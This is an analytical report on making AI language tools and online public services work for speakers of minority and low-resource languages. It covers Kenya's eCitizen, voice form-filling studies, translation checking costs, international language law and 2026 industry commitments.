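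Meta's engineers did all this with more computing power than most language centres have. But retraining the smallest speech model took only an hour on 32 graphics processors, which a university could rent. The transcripts cost more, since seven hours of speech could take one person more than ten weeks to transcribe. People outside the big companies can do this work too, as the South Tyrolean project did when it adapted Whisper to the local dialects in much the same way.

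A community that adapts a downloaded model can keep its recordings on its own computers, which meets part of Te Hiku's objection to handing them over. The community can also decide what counts as a mistake. If Igo speakers find an 18.8% error rate good enough for searching their archive but not for captions, they can use the model only for search.

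## Online public services in Kenya's languages

Kenyans register businesses, file taxes and apply for passports and student loans on eCitizen, the government's website for public services. It offers more than 22,000 services, mainly in English and only as text. Switching the site to Swahili usually changes little beyond the page headers. Yet Kenya has more than sixty languages of its own, and many people learn English third, after their home language and Swahili.

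Two researchers at Kenya's Maseno University asked people what makes online public services hard to use and proposed language technologies that might help (Amol and Wanzare, 2026, *AI for eGovernance*).

### What users and staff reported

They interviewed six users individually, then held a roundtable with eleven more people. The participants were 15 users and two support staff from Huduma Centres, the government's walk-in service offices. Twelve of the users had used HELB, the student loans board, and ten had used iTax, the tax system. Three had used Ajira Digital, which teaches digital skills, and one had used the Youth Enterprise Development Fund, which lends to young people's businesses.

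An Ajira user who also trains others found the course texts long and dense. He once had to read out the sign-up steps and fill in the forms for a visually impaired student, because the site has no audio. A first-time loan applicant paid to use a cyber café because the form was too long and complicated to complete on a phone. When loan applications open, the cafés have long queues and attendants rush. Some students have lost their funding because of the attendants' typing errors. A tax support officer estimated that over half of iTax traffic still comes from cyber cafés. Some taxpayers there file a nil return, which declares no income, when they should claim an exemption.

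Most of these complaints are about long forms and confusing rules, which trouble people who read English too. Amol and Wanzare recruited people who were easy to reach, and most had applied for student loans, so the sample probably includes few people with little English. Translating a long form into Dholuo, the language of the Luo people, won't make it short enough for a student to finish on her phone. Simplifying the English first would help her and leave less text to translate. The researchers recommend this for all new public content.

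Their other proposals are translation and summaries, dictation, text read aloud, and a chatbot that could complete a whole transaction in the user's language. For people without smartphones, they want free access through the text menus that work on any basic phone. They haven't built or tested any of this, so they report no error or completion rates. Some of the technology is already on sale. In *AI gets chatty in Swahili*, Russo (2026) describes Pawa Voice Agents, which businesses can use to build assistants that converse in several Kenyan languages.

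### A passport application, step by step

Suppose a woman in a village near Lake Victoria speaks Dholuo, gets by in Swahili and reads very little English. She needs a passport. In simplified form, her application might go like this:

| Step | Where language technology would help | What would still be in her way |
|---|---|---|
| Getting online | It wouldn't | No smartphone, signal or money for data |
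| Logging in | Reading the prompts aloud in Dholuo | A login page that keeps sending her back to the start |
| Finding out what she needs | Translating and simplifying the instructions | A missing birth certificate |
| Filling in the form | Letting her speak her answers and reading them back | Misheard names and numbers |
| Paying | Explaining the amount and how to pay it | The fee |
| Taking her papers to the office | Telling her what to bring | The journey and the paperwork |
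| Waiting | Sending spoken updates | Officials who process the application by hand |

Kenya's ICT Secretary, Mary Kerema, said in September 2026 that the system behind government websites was "still pretty manual" (Ngugi, 2026, *Kenya Has 22,000 Digital Services but Still Face a Manual Backend*). Passport applicants still bring birth certificates and other documents that the government already has on file. Kenya is developing a platform for its agencies to share data, which could spare applicants this step whatever language they speak.

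Logging in without help would also make the woman safer. In November 2026 the government was investigating reports of unauthorised access to eCitizen data and warned users not to share passwords or one-time PINs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). A person who needs a café attendant to read the screen can hardly follow that advice. A spoken assistant could replace the attendant. But fraudsters could imitate it, so the real assistant should never ask anyone to say a PIN aloud.

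### Filling in a form by voice

Speech input is the most ambitious of the proposals, and researchers in India have tested something similar. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a Hindi telephone assistant that an Indian nonprofit is piloting in rural Maharashtra to enrol mothers in a health programme. A speech recogniser transcribes each answer, and a language model picks out the name, date or number. Fixed rules check the result and choose the next question. A second model then words the question, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

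For the test, five women recorded answers in quiet and noisy conditions, at different speeds and distances from the microphone. The researchers combined these recordings into 960 simulated calls and measured the share of form fields that were correct at the end. Given perfect transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99.7% of fields right. With transcripts from three real speech recognisers, it got between 84.5% and 93.0%. With the worst combination of recogniser and language model, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points.

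Even 93% is low for an official form. If each of ten fields had an independent 93% chance of being right, the whole form would be right less than half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). The rules can reject a phone number with nine digits, but they can't detect a wrong digit in a number of the right length. So the assistant should read important answers back and let the caller correct them, or let her type numbers on the keypad. Speech technology also serves Hindi much better than Dholuo. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that recognition and translation for minority languages were often too poor to support a service for farmers, even where the separate tools existed.

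Spoken questions may still keep more people going to the end of a form. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) compared ways of putting the same ten questions to 315 women with little schooling in rural northern India. These are the average shares of questions they answered:

| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
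| Volunteer reading from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form in standard Hindi, with optional audio | 51% |
| Automated phone call in standard Hindi | 74% |
| Phone assistant with respectful greetings, slower speech and local phrasing | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address, a matching voice and sounds like "hmm" | 89% |

Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and only three or four volunteers handled each one, so one friendly volunteer could have affected the results. Literacy can't fully explain the results, because the women who did worst had a person reading to them. Some questions were about periods and contraception, and women may have found it easier to give such answers to a machine than to a local volunteer. A driving licence form has no such questions, so the benefit there could be smaller.

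### Swahili, Dholuo or Sheng

Amol and Wanzare want eCitizen in Swahili and other Kenyan languages but don't say which others should come first. If the government chose by the data available, it would start with Dholuo and Luhya, which have a collection of text and speech that Wanzare helped to build. Both are spoken in the west of the country, and people there may or may not have the greatest need.

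Services in Swahili would reach the most people. When O'Brien and Cadwell surveyed 197 Kenyans for *Translation Facilitates Comprehension of Health-Related Crisis Information*, only a handful named Swahili as their mother tongue, but 189 named it as their second-best language, and English was usually third.

However, people who learn a second language at the market may not know its words for taxes and permits. Kemp (2024) makes this point in *Language and Digital Humanitarian Action*, a study for the mobile industry body GSMA and the language nonprofit CLEAR Global. She adds that speech recognisers and search engines are unlikely to work well for people who speak a second language with an unfamiliar accent and spell it in their own way. A Swahili version of eCitizen would therefore need plain wording and testing with second-language speakers.

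Sheng is the fast-changing mixed speech of young people in Kenya's cities, built largely from Swahili and English. The Ajira trainer suggested including it in automatic translation, but the proposed design doesn't explain how. Kemp found more support for using Sheng at a Kenyan platform for young people, which uses it for sensitive subjects because Swahili and English make its users feel "back to school". That is a good reason to use Sheng in a conversation about health, but the terms of a loan agreement must mean the same thing to everyone for years, which is difficult in speech that changes so quickly. A sensible compromise would be an assistant that understands questions in Sheng and answers in plain Swahili, much as many German dialect speakers wanted software to understand their dialect without writing it.

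### Who gets left out in an emergency

Humanitarian agencies also have to choose which languages to use, and they have less time to decide. Kemp drew on surveys and interviews from late 2023 with 115 participants, mainly civil society groups and organisations that run digital services. About a third of the civil society groups surveyed said that people in the communities they support had no digital services in their own languages. The respondents volunteered, and Uganda and Guatemala were overrepresented, so the true share could be quite different.

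During Pakistan's floods in 2022, the authorities sent some text-message warnings only in Urdu and English, and speakers of Saraiki, Balochi and Sindhi missed vital information. In northeast Nigeria, displaced people register for aid through messages in English and Hausa. Mafa speakers often have to ask someone else to translate, which gives thieves a chance to steal their aid.

Service providers mostly blamed cost. One estimated that translating, adapting and recording all its content in one more language would cost about $10,000. Funders also tend to judge a service by how many people it reaches, which favours the biggest languages. For example, the backers of an app for reporting gender-based violence wanted to launch it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and prioritise French. Less than 2.5% of people there speak mainly French at home. Many more have learned some, but women who missed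 school are among the least likely to know it.

Agencies also lack information about whom they exclude, because a platform's records cover only the people who use it. iTax records could mislead officials even about users. If over half the traffic comes from cyber cafés, many sessions in English reflect the attendant's language, not necessarily the taxpayer's. To find out who needs another language, the government would have to ask both people in the queue and people who never come.

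### Does a familiar language change what people do?

O'Brien and Cadwell tested understanding directly. In early 2015, community health workers showed some of the 197 Kenyans an Ebola poster in English and others the same poster in Swahili. Afterwards, those shown the English poster answered 16% of the questions correctly, while those shown the Swahili one answered 93% correctly. The English-poster group also said "don't know" less often than the whole group had before seeing a poster (6% against 23%), but gave a larger share of wrong answers (78% against 69%). The English poster may have made some of them more confident without making them better informed.

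The gap is very large, but its exact size is uncertain. The health workers asked all the questions in Swahili, which favoured people who had just read the answers in that language, and the researchers do not say that they assigned the posters at random. Before people read the poster, only 8% of their answers to the four opening questions were correct, which is odd because these were yes-or-no questions and guessing should have got about half right. Perhaps many people shared the same misconceptions, or perhaps the health workers recorded the answers incorrectly. The result is still good evidence that Swahili works much better than English for people like these. Of those surveyed, 82% would rather have heard health information than read it.

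A much larger experiment found a far smaller effect. Kenya's agriculture ministry and the nonprofit PxD run a free text-message advice service for farmers. In 2018 the service asked about half of 97,091 farmers, chosen at random, whether they preferred English or Swahili, according to PxD's *The Effect of a Language Prompt on Farmers’ Platform Engagement*. The question raised the share who completed registration on the first day by 3.7 percentage points, but it didn't make farmers use the service more afterwards. PxD's *The Effect of a Language Preference Question on Quiz Scores*, a follow-up with 994 farmers, found that the question had no significant effect on their scores in a quiz about a crop pest.

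These experiments are consistent with the poster study, because every farmer had already signed up with an English or Swahili keyword and got messages in that language. The question mattered mainly to the 22% who switched languages. If it affected nobody else, registration among them rose by about 17 points (3.7 ÷ 0.22), which is substantial. Farmers switched in both directions about equally often, so a site that put everyone into Swahili would annoy some of the people it was meant to help. Neither experiment offered farmers a local language.

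American evidence also shows that people don't always use a translation when one is available. Users of an online application for a public programme could choose Spanish or Chinese, but about 40% of Spanish speakers and 68% of Cantonese speakers applied in English, according to GovLoop's *Reach more people by exploring barriers across languages*. In *A Field Experiment to Promote Low-Income Assistance Programs*, Teodoro and Smith (2025) report that bilingual English and Spanish letters and postcards about help with sewer bills drew slightly fewer responses than English-only ones. This average over all customers could hide a gain among people who read only Spanish, but it shows that adding a language can lower the overall response, perhaps because a bilingual card is more crowded.

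The best evidence that language affects people's outcomes comes from work with human interpreters. In 2018, Royal Darwin Hospital in northern Australia hired a coordinator to get interpreters for more Aboriginal patients. *Does improved interpreter uptake reduce self-discharge rates in hospitalised patients?* (O’Connor, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the change. The share of patients needing an interpreter who had one booked rose from 12.6% to 17.5%. The share of Aboriginal patients who left hospital against medical advice fell from 12% to 10%, or about 220 fewer people in a year.

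The extra interpreting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Interpreters completed 607 bookings that year, up from about 380 the year before. To account for the drop, almost every additional booking would have had to stop a patient from leaving, yet most patients stay anyway. The coordinator also supported interpreters on the wards and taught staff about patients' needs, and the hospital was already trying to reduce early departures in other ways. The study had no comparison hospital. It still suggests that better communication, together with someone whose job is to arrange it, can change an important outcome, but a translation app would provide only part of that.

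### When nobody checks the translation

Amol and Wanzare cite research in which South Africans using public services in Indigenous languages encountered mistranslated policy terms and had to rely on relatives to complete online forms. Amol and Wanzare don't say whether people or machines made the translation errors. People could have made them, since a human contractor produced the gibberish that the US disaster agency sent to Alaska.

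In 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a machine translation error. He had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Police questioned him for hours before they realised the mistake. No officer who knew Arabic had read the post before the arrest.

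A minute of checking would have prevented that. Checking eCitizen would take much longer. Suppose each service has 1,000 words of instructions and a bilingual checker can correct 500 words an hour:

22,000 services × 2 hours = 44,000 hours

That is about 24 years of full-time work for one language. The 100 most used services would take only 200 hours, or five weeks, so the government could afford to start with those in several languages. It would also have to pay for updating and rechecking the translations in each language whenever a fee or rule changes, because an outdated translation can mislead people as badly as a wrong one.

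Machine translation cuts costs less than one might expect. Talk to Loop, a platform where people reported problems with aid, used software to transcribe and translate messages, and its moderators corrected the results. It estimated that the software saved moderators about 25% of their time, according to Kemp. The platform worked in 15 languages but suspended operations in February 2024 for lack of money.

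A chatbot is harder to check than a page of instructions because it writes a new answer for each person. If it had 10,000 conversations a day and gave one answer in each, checking them at five minutes per answer would take more than 800 hours a day. The government could instead have people approve a fixed set of answers in each language and use the model only to choose which one fits each question. People could still get the wrong answer, but it would make sense. A Dholuo speaker could also record each approved answer once, so the service would not need a synthetic voice.

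### Easier applications, but no more jobs

Amol and Wanzare stress that none of this can remove unemployment or unequal schooling. If the youth loan fund has a fixed amount to lend, for example, a Swahili application might bring in more young people from rural areas, but it wouldn't increase the number of loans. It would make the competition fairer, which is worth doing, but the government shouldn't count every extra application as a new business. The benefit is more direct for student loans and taxes, where someone who already qualifies can lose money because of a mistake on a form.

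Language may also matter less to some excluded groups than the researchers' emphasis suggests. They cite a study that linked older Kenyans' absence from online services to weak digital skills, lack of confidence and poor infrastructure, not just to the platform's design. These people might still need help even if eCitizen worked perfectly in their language.

Some of the humanitarian providers in Kemp's study use digital services for the 60–70% of people they can reach that way, which leaves staff more time to see the others in person. Kenya could use its Huduma Centres to serve people its digital services don't reach, but the centres are unevenly spread, and the plan would fail if the government closed some because its software had improved. Rwanda has kept both its digital platform, IremboGov, which works in Kinyarwanda, and a network of agents to help people who struggle to use it.

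## Laws and voluntary commitments on language and AI

Swahili is an official language of Kenya, and the country's constitution obliges the state to promote the development and use of indigenous languages. Yet eCitizen is still mainly in English. A duty worded so generally leaves a government free to decide what counts as promotion. At the international level, four texts come closest to obliging anyone to include a language in digital services or AI:

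| Text | Whom it binds | Does it mention digital tools? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Article 13 (2007) | Nobody directly | No |
| European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages (1992) | Countries that have ratified it | No, only press, radio, television and similar media |
| European Parliament resolution on language equality in the digital age (2018) | Nobody | Yes, throughout |
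| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Yes, but with no duty to support any minority language |

### What each text requires

Article 13 of the UN Declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to "revitalize, use, develop and transmit" their languages. It also requires states to ensure that they can "understand and be understood" in political, legal and administrative proceedings, with interpreters if necessary. Booking an asylum appointment is an administrative matter, so the article applies fairly well to the Mam speakers who had to use CBP One. But they could not have sued under it, because a declaration is not a treaty. The Declaration gains legal force only when a country writes it into its own law, as Canada began to do in 2021.

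The part about being understood also helps speakers of contact varieties. It covers whatever language a person needs in order to understand, so a Kriol speaker could appeal to it as easily as a Warlpiri speaker. Most speakers of Haitian Creole or Nigerian Pidgin could not, because the Declaration covers only Indigenous peoples.

About 25 countries have ratified the European Charter, a treaty. For each language a country wants to protect most fully, it chooses at least 35 measures from a long list. One measure on the list is to provide "widely used administrative texts and forms" in the language, which could reasonably include an online tax form. A committee of experts checks and reports on what governments have done, but no court can order them to comply.

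The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages protects languages "traditionally used within a given territory" by a minority of a country's citizens. It expressly excludes dialects of the official language and the languages of migrants. These exclusions together cover most contact varieties in Europe. Jamaican Creole in London is a migrants' language, and a British equivalent of Aboriginal English would count as a dialect of English. Réunion Creole has a better claim to protection because it developed on the island, but France has never ratified the Charter.

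Governments also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a dialect. Germany protects Low German under the Charter but not Bavarian. A government that is prejudiced against a creole, seeing it as a bad version of the official language, can therefore classify it as a dialect and avoid any obligation to its speakers.

The European Parliament's resolution addresses the subject much more directly, calling for a "large-scale, long-term coordinated funding programme" for language technology. The EU later funded the project that produced the Digital Language Equality metric. But the resolution is only a request to the European Commission and the member states, which are free to ignore it.

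The AI Act has penalties, but its language rules mostly concern paperwork, such as instructions that the organisations using a system can understand. The most promising provision requires training data for "high-risk" systems, including those that sort emergency calls, to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. A company that sells a system for calls in French does not need Breton data, because Breton is not part of that purpose. However, the data should reflect the people who will be calling, so the company would have trouble justifying a system that fails on French with a strong Réunion accent. The Act may therefore do more for speakers of non-standard forms of an official language, whom the Charter excludes, than for speakers of the languages that the Charter protects. This reading is untested and applies only to high-risk uses.

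### Birnie's gap

In *No language left behind?*, Birnie (2025) argues that none of these bodies of law fully covers minority languages. She divides a digital system into input, process and output. To use a chatbot in Scottish Gaelic, for example, someone needs a connection, a keyboard and enough schooling to write the language. The model needs Gaelic training data, and its answers have to be accurate. Collecting that data raises privacy questions, especially in a small community where a recording can easily identify someone. Treaties on minorities cover some of the schooling and privacy law covers some of the data, but nobody is responsible for whether the whole system works.

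The Charter and a related Council of Europe treaty on national minorities also predate the rise of the internet, and their articles on media concentrate on broadcasting. A 2022 report written with the Charter's secretariat called for "resolute action" to make AI tools available in minority languages but, as Birnie notes, didn't explain what that action should be. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution does address AI but, unlike the treaties, is not binding. It called for AI that would "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", including through multilingual training data.

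Birnie proposes an overarching framework or body to bring together human rights, minority-language protection and AI rules. She also wants governments to reinterpret the existing treaties for digital life and help communities contribute accurate data. Her diagnosis is convincing, but she does not specify the body's powers or budget. If it could only publish reports, as the Charter's experts do, companies would have little reason to listen. If it adopted the Charter's definition of a language, it would still exclude most contact varieties.

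A smaller reform might achieve more in the short run. Without amending the treaty, the Charter's experts could routinely ask governments which online forms work in each protected language and whether anyone has tested them with speakers. A 2019 report called for their monitoring to include a way to assess new media.

### A minimum viable dataset

The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which wants everyone to be able to use the internet in their own language, asked what a language needs before AI can support it. In July 2026 it published a report on the "minimum viable dataset", the least data that would make a given kind of tool worthwhile. CODI's *Towards an equitable cultural and linguistic representation and participation* lists the working group's aims, which include standards for who owns the data and separate requirements for different uses.

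An early version of the scheme is public. Vergnolle (2026), in *MVD Progression Roadmap*, passed on a proposal by Grant McNulty, another member of the group, with three tiers:

| Tier | Tools |
|---|---|
| Search and discovery | Search, spelling and a first digital presence |
| Responsive tools | Machine translation, speech recognition and question answering |
| Generative AI | Language models adapted to write in the language and produce cultural content |

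A community would choose a tier, look up the minimum for it and compare that with what it already has. McNulty wanted three kinds of minimum. The first would be technical and come from counting documents and models, much as ABAQUS does. The second would be a checklist based on the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The third would be a minimum quality for the cultural content. A language with millions of scraped web pages could pass the technical test for a chatbot but fail the CARE checklist because nobody had asked its speakers for permission.

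Vergnolle suggested that communities assess their position before choosing a goal. That seems wiser, since people may want different things once they know what each would require. The group was still debating basic points in late May, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Please review MVD Final Report v4 by 03 June 2026*, asked members whether the tiers described a language's present state or set thresholds to reach, and whether culture should be a main component or part of the gap analysis.

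By July, CODI had given culture a prominent place. *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, CODI's announcement of the finished report, treats technical readiness, cultural representation and community governance as all necessary. The framework is meant to help communities protect their ownership of data and set their own priorities, and CODI plans to turn it into a practical toolkit. This is a clear improvement on indices that raise a language's score for every dataset, whoever controls it.

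The announcement gives no amounts of data for any tool, and a single figure for all languages would be hard to defend. When Meta retrained its smallest speech recogniser, about nine hours of speech were plenty for Upper Sorbian, but nearly eight hours hardly helped with Eloyi. Requiring a minimum quality, such as transcripts that most speakers can follow, would make more sense than requiring a fixed number of hours.

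Varieties without a standard are a harder problem, and the announcement has no specific provision for them. McNulty's first tier includes spelling, an awkward starting point for Nigerian Pidgin or Swiss German, whose speakers showed little enthusiasm for spellcheckers. To count documents, someone also has to decide which ones are in the variety. Aboriginal English would probably score close to zero, because almost everything written in it is classified as English.

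*How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, by Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues at the language nonprofit CLEAR Global, sets out some of the questions that such a framework would have to answer. Its example is Rohingya, which has between 1.8 and 2.8 million speakers, most of them in or from Myanmar. Someone has to choose which variety a voice system should understand and which script it should write. If no standard spelling exists, someone must also decide where one will come from, or how to score transcripts that spell a word differently. Kemp and colleagues consider all of these questions open. A toolkit that asked only for "a dataset in Rohingya" would leave the most important decisions to whoever collected it.

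### Sixty signatures

On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories announced a joint commitment on language and AI. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation among them. Other signatories include African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat, Senegal's telecommunications ministry, the British foreign ministry, Rwanda's public services platform IremboGov, UNICEF, the World Bank and an archbishop. Meta and Te Hiku Media are not on the list, although Meta's systems cover more languages than almost anyone else's.

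The main goal of the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is that, within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". The partners intend to start work within a year on open data, honest measurement, working tools, and safe use that protects privacy, consent and data sovereignty.

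The commitment sets a final deadline of September 2031 but no intermediate deadlines, sums of money or penalties. The partners promise to report on progress, and the coalition will work out its structure and governance over the coming year. A secretariat will track each signatory's commitments, and the foundation may nudge partners to fill large gaps, according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*. The foundation had pledged $1 billion the week before for AI in health, education and farming, but it is unclear how much of that will go to languages.

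For comparison, New Zealand awarded Te Hiku 13 million New Zealand dollars (roughly 8 million US dollars) for its language platform. At that cost, the entire billion would cover about 125 languages. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper, so the money could cover more languages, but this wouldn't give each community an institution of its own.

The goal's wording also makes success too easy to claim. It only requires that people can use AI tools, so a company could point to a Tok Pisin option in a menu as evidence. Elsewhere in the text, the signatories write that AI must work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", which would be a good test. Australia's governments adopted Target 17 before they had a satisfactory way to measure it, and they still can't say whether they are on track. The coalition may avoid this problem if it agrees on a test, with pass marks, before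 it starts counting people.

Counting people rather than languages will shape what the partners do. The commitment doesn't explain where the figure of 3.4 billion comes from, but it happens to match the total for the four lowest classes in Joshi and colleagues' scheme:

| Class | Languages | Speakers | Share of 3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | 32% |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | 9% |
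| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | 29% |
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 29% |

If those are the people the coalition has in mind, it could get 71% of the way to its goal by serving 269 languages, while doing nothing for the 2,191 in class 0. Some would call that a sensible order of work. The Center for Global Development argues that, with limited money, funders should collect the data that makes useful services possible for large groups, and let local people judge whether the results are intelligible. This would favour Nigerian Pidgin, which has been neglected relative to its size, while Warlpiri would have to wait.

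Google, one of the partners, is already funding an effort to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, partly to capture dialects within languages. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". That admission is useful because outsiders can check in a year whether the products have improved.

### Duties or funding

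One argument for binding duties is that companies can't be relied on to serve every language voluntarily. OpenGlobalRights' *A language of no importance* argues that global platforms with budgets in the billions spend money only on languages that matter to their business. CODI's *Global Web* (2026) found that aid programmes also rarely make linguistic diversity an explicit requirement, although more than half of the local organisations it surveyed said that the communities they serve can't navigate the internet effectively in their own languages. Funders can also change their minds, whereas a binding duty would still apply after a grant ran out and would let people who had been shut out of a service complain.

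Another weakness of voluntary promises on AI is that the people making them usually decide whether they have kept them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, AI developers made a non-binding commitment to test their models in more languages. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls this a massive step forward, since testing had paid so little attention to language, but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. A company could machine-translate an English test into 20 languages, publish the scores and learn very little about how speakers of those languages use its product.

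But legal duties can produce token compliance too. If a law required every public website to be available in all of a country's languages by next year, a poor government with sixty languages would probably machine-translate its pages and publish them unchecked, because checking a site as big as eCitizen would take years. The government would have complied with the law, but its official instructions would be full of mistakes. OpenGlobalRights accepts that many linguistically diverse states lack the money to meet existing standards.

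Laws also have to define which languages they cover, and the Charter shows that some speakers are left out as a result. A foundation can pay for a speech recogniser for Sheng or Aboriginal English without settling whether either is a language. It can also move faster, and drop a project that speakers turn out not to want. For contact varieties, voluntary funding may be the only realistic source of money for years.

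A government controls its own forms and offices, so it is fair to require it to ensure that people can understand and be understood there, through software, a recorded message or an interpreter. This duty would apply whether or not a person's language variety had a standard form. It would also have stopped Norwegian schools from giving Sámi pupils laptops without Sámi spelling tools. Building a speech recogniser is much less certain to succeed, so grants make more sense than legal requirements for that work.

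Governments could now require AI companies, at little cost, to publish test results for each language they list, including those in which their products do badly. This wouldn't force any company to support Dholuo, but a Kenyan official choosing a system would know how well it worked in each listed language. CODI, which signed the joint commitment, has already called on its fellow signatories to test their systems in low-resource languages.

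### The right to stay out

Some Indigenous writers and activists in Mexico want communities to decide for themselves whether inclusion in AI is good for their languages. Almost everyone in this debate assumes that it is. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes the views of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist from the Ayuujk (Mixe) people of Oaxaca. She asks whether AI is needed at all, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes, and whether putting Indigenous languages into commercial models would turn them into vehicles for capitalism.

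She objects to the terms on which technology in these languages is offered, not to the technology itself. If digital tools were collective goods that everyone could use freely and fairly, she writes, nobody would dispute that Indigenous languages belonged in AI. She also criticises states for encouraging storytelling apps in Indigenous languages while neglecting systems for health care, justice and public administration, a practice she calls "glottowashing". She worries that people who raise such objections will be dismissed as technophobes.

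Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, thinks people wrongly believe that a language revives once an AI system has learned it. He argues that its survival depends on planning and on parents passing it to their children. The cases of Irish and Welsh support his view of revival well, since good software has not by itself made people speak either language at home. Martínez also sees little value in putting a language into software that its speakers don't own, but such software can still be useful to them.

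In May 2026, fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met for three days in San Cristóbal de las Casas, in Chiapas, to discuss whether and how they wanted to engage with AI. The choice was no longer entirely up to the Tsotsil speakers, because their language would have been in Meta's translation system even if their community had refused. Meta had described the system two months earlier and had tested it on Tsotsil (which it spells Tzotzil), with very poor results.

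The main difficulty with a collective right to refuse is deciding who may exercise it. Tsotsil has hundreds of thousands of speakers in many towns. An assembly in one town can withhold its own recordings, but it can hardly speak for a migrant in another country who wants her phone to read her a letter. People who speak only Tsotsil would also lose the most from a refusal, while bilingual activists could go on using Spanish. A refusal should therefore never excuse the state from providing interpreters.

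A right over particular material, such as an elder's stories or a radio archive, is easier to defend, and Te Hiku's licences protect material of this kind. Article 31 of the UN Declaration supports this by giving Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions. Neither of the 2026 proposals goes quite so far. The joint commitment promises consent and data sovereignty, but it also calls for data under open licences, and a community that stays out would count as a shortfall against the 3.4 billion. In McNulty's draft for CODI, a community begins by choosing one of three tiers, all of which involve using AI.

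The AI Act does more to help keep text out of a model than to help get a language into one. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out of data mining. But only copyright holders can opt out, and a speech community as such holds no copyright. For many Indigenous languages, the largest available text is a Bible translation, which its publisher can license to an AI company without asking the people who speak the language.
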